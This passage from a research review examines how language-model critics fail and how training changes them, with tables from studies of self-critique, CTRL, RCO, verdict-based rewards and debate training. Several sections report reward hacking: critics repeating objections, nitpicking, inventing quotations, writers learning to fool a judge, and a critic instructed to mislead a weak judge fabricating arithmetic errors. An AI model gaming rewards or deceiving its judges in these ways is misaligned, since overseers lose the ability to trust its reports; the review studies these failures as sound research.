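The self-critic caught the most wrong answers, but it also rejected over a third of the correct ones. Its d′ is about 1.45, compared with about 2.2 for gpt-oss-20b, so it was stricter but worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The 12-point gain from gpt-oss-20b is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point gain from self-review could be, and so could the difference between the two critics' final accuracies.

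The weak critic approved nearly everything, sometimes in confident technical language. For one problem, the author's answer was 6 and the correct answer was 133. Llama-3.1-8B listed no errors and wrote, "The solution correctly identifies the basin of attraction of the origin". It also called the area and the final answer correct. Like the empty praise described earlier, this critique restates the solution's steps without testing any of them.

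Tanveer sorted every rejection by what happened to the answer:

- A repair turns a wrong answer into a correct one.
- Damage turns a correct answer into a wrong one.
- A miscorrection replaces one wrong answer with another.
- No change means that the revision gives the same answer as before.

| Outcome | Self-critic's rejections | gpt-oss-20b's rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 9 | 12 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 |
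| Miscorrection | 23 | 12 |
| No change, answer wrong | 9 | 3 |
| No change, answer correct | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 59 | 28 |

The self-critic made 6.6 rejections for each repair, compared with 2.3 for gpt-oss-20b. Self-review looks fairly safe, with three cases of damage, only because the author kept its answer after the other 15 false rejections. In one of the three, the critic claimed that an argument about 17 circles was flawed, and the author replaced the correct answer of 17 with 7.

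If the author had acted on all 18 false rejections and made each correct answer wrong, accuracy would have fallen from 52% to 43%, even with the nine repairs. So a developer who counted only the correct answers that became wrong would learn more about the author's reluctance to revise than about the critic.

The study is small, and its critics saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution because of a provider's limit. They were given a note that earlier steps were missing, but a critic might still treat the missing steps as a gap and reject a correct answer. This may partly explain the self-critic's harshness.

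The same provider limit cut off 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, and Tanveer counted these as approvals. He notes that this can only have lowered the model's detection rate. It may also have lowered its false rejection rate, because some of those reviews might have ended by rejecting a correct answer. With so few errors to count, one more false rejection would reduce gpt-oss-20b's d′ from about 2.2 to 1.9.

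### Why self-critics can look both kind and harsh

Lu and colleagues found that strong models approve too many of their own wrong answers, while Tanveer's self-critic rejected too many correct ones. Both results can hold because self-critics differ in how strict they are. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers to a set of chat questions with other judges' ratings of the same answers. The self-ratings ranged from 38% below the other judges' ratings to 90% above them.

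A critic's strictness also depends on the task and the prompt. GPT-4 falsely rejected 15.5% of correct plans in Blocksworld but 97.1% in a disguised version of Blocksworld. When Stechly and colleagues asked it to reason step by step before judging graph colourings, its false rejection rate fell from 95.8% to 60.2% and its false approval rate rose from 6.5% to 10.7%. GPT-4 also got better at telling correct colourings from incorrect ones (d′ rose from about −0.2 to 1.0), but the self-critique loop still solved none of the colouring problems.

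A critic with poor discernment can seem too harsh or too kind, depending on its threshold. Tanveer's self-critic seemed too harsh. Suppose a new prompt lowered its false rejection rate to 2%, the same as gpt-oss-20b's, but left its d′ at 1.45. It would then detect only about 27% of wrong answers, compared with gpt-oss-20b's 56%, and would seem far too kind.

Shared errors would explain why self-critique has low discernment at either setting. A critic that repeats the author's mistake can't tell that the step is wrong, and a stricter prompt only makes it reject more answers for other reasons. But Tanveer's results don't establish this, because gpt-oss-20b may be better at olympiad mathematics than the author. A fairer test would have both models solve the problems and review both sets of solutions. If each model were less discerning about its own solutions than about the other's, a difference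 in ability could not fully explain the results.

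## How training produces and reduces these failures

Training can change both a critic's verdicts and its critiques, but it mainly improves whatever the reward measures. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that received the highest reward. If the reward depends only on the verdict, for example, a vague critique scores as well as a specific one with the same verdict. Failures that don't lower the reward can therefore persist, and failures that raise it can become more common.

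### Copying a stronger model's critiques

In the simplest kind of training, the developer collects critiques from a strong model and fine-tunes a weaker one to reproduce them, without using a reward. The weaker model learns the strong model's mistakes along with its insights, because the training treats every example as correct.

In *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model separately on each of four datasets. GPT-4 alone wrote the critiques in three of them, and the fourth, MultiCritique, combines critiques from several models. GPT-4 also scored the fine-tuned models' critiques from 1 to 10.

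| Training data | Verdicts (F1) | Critique text | Revisions that pass, mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 3.73 | 14.5% |
| Auto-J | 67.8 | 3.56 | 14.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 58.7 | 4.42 | 15.8% |
| Feedback-Collection | 49.8 | 2.54 | 18.8% |
| MultiCritique | 75.2 | 5.71 | 19.3% |

Training on Auto-J's data greatly improved the model's verdicts but made its critiques slightly worse, which shows that imitation can improve a model's verdicts without improving its critiques. The comparison doesn't prove that the model copied GPT-4's faults, because nobody counted the same fault in both the examples and the trained critic's output.

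MultiCritique tries to remove the faults before training:

1. Eleven models answer 10,700 queries, and a reward model helps select a poor, a middling and a good response to each.
2. GPT-4 describes the task, lists criteria for judging it and, except in mathematics and code, writes a reference answer.
3. Four models critique each response separately. Every objection has to give the location of the flaw, a description, a suggested fix, the criterion it violates and its severity.
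4. GPT-4 reads all four critiques, sorts each objection into one of seven quality categories, merges the accurate ones and corrects or drops the rest.

The four models do not discuss the response, because early trials showed that they were easily swayed by one another's critiques.

Pooling critiques from four models helped only a little. A critic trained on the pooled critiques scored 5.17 for its text, and its revisions passed 20.9% of the time. A critic trained only on GPT-4's critiques, from the same pipeline, scored 5.07, and its revisions passed 18.4% of the time.

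Lan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to favour critiques with fewer and milder faults. Since GPT-4 might have misjudged the faults, they checked each pair of critiques by having four small models each revise the response eight times per critique. They kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average.

| Stage | Agreement with human ratings of responses | Critique text | Revisions that pass |
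|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 58.2 | 5.71 | 19.3% |
| After, with the revision check | 63.3 | 6.07 | 19.3% |
| After, without the revision check | 63.1 | 4.84 | 18.8% |

Without the check, the critic's ratings of responses improved almost as much as with it, but its critiques became worse than before. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have missed this decline.

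The gain in the critique text score from 5.71 to 6.07 is less certain. GPT-4 classified the faults in the training data and also scored the finished critics, so the critic may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4 scores highly. The pass rate of the revisions, which doesn't depend on GPT-4's scoring, did not rise.

### Rewarding only the verdict

Many critics compare two responses, write a critique and say which response is better. Developers often reward them only for picking the right one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often a correct pick came with a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons with human critiques, and counted a critique as flawed if too few of its main points matched those in the human critique.

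By this measure, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks and 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had flawed critiques, compared with 44.2% for RM-R1, a 7B critic trained with rewards only for its picks. In one example, a critic compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and picked the better one for its structure, but the human reviewer had objected to historical errors in the other.

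The mismatch was very rare when models solved mathematics problems, because guessing a correct number is much harder than guessing which of two responses is better.

A critique can also differ from the human one because it makes a good point that the person left out. The team therefore labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or unsound. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right label 91.8% of the time when it compared their main points with the human critique, and 73.5% of the time when it judged them without the human critique. The cheaper GPT-5 mini was right 85.7% of the time with the human critique and 49.0% without it. The sample is small, but the gaps are large enough to suggest that a model's unaided opinion of a critique is a poor reward.

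### Rewarding agreement with human critiques

Wang and colleagues then trained critics with a reward that depends on the critique as well as the pick:

- A wrong pick earns 0.
- A right pick earns 1.
- A right pick earns a bonus if the critique's main points match the human critique's with an F1 score above 0.5.
- An output in the wrong format earns −1.

Human critiques were available for only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs. For the rest, a second model predicted the bonus, and the team kept updating that model as the critic's writing changed. In an earlier trial, giving the bonus only where a human critique existed worked worse than giving no bonus.

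The bonus raised the 7B critic's average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) The wording of the critiques changed more noticeably. The critic used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a critic trained on verdicts alone. It wrote "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated" more often, and "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful" less often.

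These counts suggest less routine praise, but critiques with a varied vocabulary can still be wrong. A revision test gives better evidence. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro edit responses using only the critiques, and 87.2% of the edited programs passed, compared with 82.3% when the critiques came from the verdict-only critic. On competition mathematics, the figures were 68.4% and 67.0%.

The critics also learned to exploit the new reward. When the reward measured only how many of the human's points a critique covered, the critic produced far too many objections. The F1 score discouraged this, but after long training the critic began repeating the same objection, which raised its reward while its picks got worse. The team had to instruct the model comparing the critiques to look for repetition first.

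Li and colleagues retested this reward against verdict-only training when they developed EnGRICH. The table gives average accuracy over their seven benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Verdict and similarity to human critiques | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

The similarity bonus made almost no difference to accuracy in either model. EnGRICH did better by giving correct picks a bonus based on Keypoint-F1, the score described earlier for covering a list of expected points. If all the critic's attempts pick the wrong response, EnGRICH shows the critic which points one attempt missed or got wrong and lets it try again. This feedback doesn't reveal the right pick, so the critic can't just switch its answer.

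Removing EnGRICH's reward for covering the points made in human critiques lowered Gemma's average accuracy by about two percentage points, but raised the share of its correct picks with flawed critiques from 17.1% to 25.8%. Supervising the critique therefore affected the text more than the verdict. The test favours EnGRICH somewhat, because it measures agreement with human critiques, which the reward also encourages. But two editing models not used in training also produced better revisions with EnGRICH's critiques.

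### Rewarding a better revision

A developer can also use the revision test as the reward. This favours advice that a writer can use, but it doesn't check whether the advice correctly describes the original response.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to code in a method called CTRL. Their critic, a 32B version of Qwen2.5-Coder, writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. It learns in two stages:

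1. The team runs each program against tests and turns the result into a hint. If the program passes, the hint recommends brief praise. If it fails completely, the hint recommends a fresh start, and if it fails in part, the hint shows a failing test or the error. The model writes a critique with the hint, and the team then fine-tunes it to write that critique without the hint.
2. The critic writes eight critiques of each program, and a fixed model revises the program using each one. A critique earns 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

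The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, after one revision. Repaired and broken programs are shares of all programs.

| Critic | Verdicts (average F1) | Repaired | Broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | – | – | 7.88% |
| Before training | 61.2 | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After stage 1 | 68.6 | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| After stage 2 | 69.1 | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |

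The first stage produced nearly all of the improvement in verdicts but did not improve the final pass rate. Revisions based on its critiques broke almost two-fifths of the programs that had been correct (3.03 of 7.88). The second stage reduced that share to about a ninth, although its reward doesn't depend on the verdict. So learning to recognize faulty code was largely separate from learning to give helpful advice.

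The verdict scores in the table are averages of separate F1 scores for passing and failing programs. The paper gives the final critic 93.2 for passing programs and 45.0 for failing ones, but these labels are probably reversed. If only about 8% of the programs pass, an F1 of 93.2 on them would leave too few errors for a score as low as 45.0 on the rest. If the labels are reversed, the final critic scored only 45.0 on passing programs, so it was still poor at recognizing correct ones.

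One of the published critiques shows how this reward could fail to penalize a false claim. The task is to count the substrings that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The program counts each kind correctly and adds the totals, so it counts substrings that meet both conditions twice. The critic mentions this overlap but also wrongly claims that the program doesn't consider every substring. It then recommends checking all of them with nested loops, which would give the right count even if the writer didn't understand the original mistake. In training, this critique would earn the full reward if the new program passed.

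In another sample, the critic outlines a new algorithm in five steps, although its prompt forbids direct solutions. Programs revised with the trained critic's feedback were also less similar to the originals than programs revised through self-critique (average similarity scores of 0.31 and 0.48). On LiveCodeBench, a set of newer problems, 16.6% of the revised programs timed out, compared with 10.5% of the originals. These results would fit a critic that recommends replacing programs instead of repairing them. But some bad programs need replacing, and Xie and colleagues did not score the critiques for accuracy.

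The benefits also depended on the writer and the problems. With GPT-4o as the writer, the trained critic raised the pass rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o's revisions passed less often with the trained critic (33.4%) than with the untrained one (35.4%).

For tasks without tests, a model can judge the revisions. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) calls this method RCO and applies it to dialogue, summaries and question answering as well as mathematics and code. A critic writes four critiques of each response, and the model that wrote the response revises it five times with each critique. Another model compares each revision with the original in both orders, which makes ten comparisons per critique. The critique's reward is the share of those comparisons that the revisions win, with a tie counting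 as half.

Yu and colleagues compared this with a more direct approach, in which the same judge read two critiques and chose the better one for training. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the revised responses to the originals in the final test. Ties again count as half a win.

| Critic | Before training | Trained on preferred critiques | Trained with RCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 70.8% | 72.3% | 81.1% |
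| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.8% | 72.9% | 84.3% |
| UltraCM-13B | 63.6% | 73.8% | 78.8% |

The writers scored 72.6% when they revised their responses without a critique. LLaMA-2-7B's critiques therefore didn't help before training, but after RCO they raised the score by about 8.5 points. Judging critiques by their effects worked better than judging them by reading them, at least when the goal was a revision that another model would prefer.

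RCO's reward can favor nitpicking over approval when the original response is already good. A critique that approves the response and leads to no change earns only 0.5, while a nitpick that leads to a slightly more polished version could earn 1. CTRL avoids this problem because a correct program that stays correct earns the full reward.

### Rewarding success in a debate

In debate training, a critic gets a higher reward when it persuades a judge that a response is wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both writer and critic, with a different prompt for each role. The writer solves a competition-style mathematics problem, and the critic responds within a word limit. The judge, a weaker model that does not change during training, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If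 six votes favour the writer, the writer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25.

This reward discourages honest approval as well as false praise. If the answer is correct and the critic says so, all eight votes may go to the writer, which gives the critic a reward of zero. The critic would get 0.125 for a baseless objection that wins a single vote.

As a result, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even though its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out steps the writer had skipped, but also to nitpick the wording of the problem, for instance by asking whether numbers should be real or complex. A prompt that asked for the strongest evidence against the solution led to the same behaviour. When the team weakened the judge, the critic also invented quotations from the solution.

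Debate still helped the writer, whose accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution and 77.3% when the reward used the correct answers. Without a critic, the writer learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy stayed near the peak. A critic can therefore improve the writer's final answers even as its critiques of correct answers become less honest.

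The critic's reward levelled off early, but the critic may still have been learning, because the writer was improving at the same time. Kenton and colleagues therefore paired critics and writers from different points in training. The critics improved clearly during roughly the first quarter of training, and the writers until about 40% of the way through.

To see whether the critic could have done better, the team trained it on solutions from a fixed writer, using the correct answers to set its reward. The critic learned to tell right answers from wrong ones reasonably well when it was rewarded for its own verdict, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The rewards for the two tasks aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that recognizing errors wasn't the main obstacle. The team suspects that the judge's votes were too inconsistent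 for the critic to learn from, or that the judge's verdict was hard to change.

The word limit, between 50 and 150 words, was also essential. In early trials without one, the critic's text grew longer until it won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. The limit prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error.

### What prompting alone achieves

Prompting a model to criticize its own code helped little in Xie and colleagues' tests. The table shows the average pass rate over three sets of programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder wrote all the programs, and its average pass rate without a critic was 38.8%.

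| Critic | After one revision | After five revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, prompted | 39.5% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 40.2% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, trained with CTRL | 41.3% | 42.8% |

After five rounds of prompted self-critique, the programs were slightly worse than at the start.

Giving the critic better information helped much more than adding another round of criticism. When the untrained model saw the test results before writing its critique, the pass rate on CodeContests rose from 7.88% to 11.76%, the same rate as with the trained critic after one revision, and no correct program became incorrect. Passing the raw test results to the writer without a critique raised the rate only to 8.97%, so the critique made the results more useful. The trained critic still has the advantage of working without tests once it is in use.

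Prompting a stronger model can also substitute for training. On Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, GPT-5 picked the better response 74.6% of the time with only a prompt. Their trained 32B critic reached 73.0%, up from 66.7% before training. In Yu and colleagues' tests, revisions based on critiques from a prompted LLaMA-3-70B scored 82.2%, close to the 84.3% for the much smaller LLaMA-3-8B after training.

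Later training can override a prompt, but it doesn't always. When Kenton and colleagues told the writer to give wrong answers, training against the judge taught the writer to solve the problems despite the instruction. When they instead told the critic to mislead a weak judge, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept accepting them.
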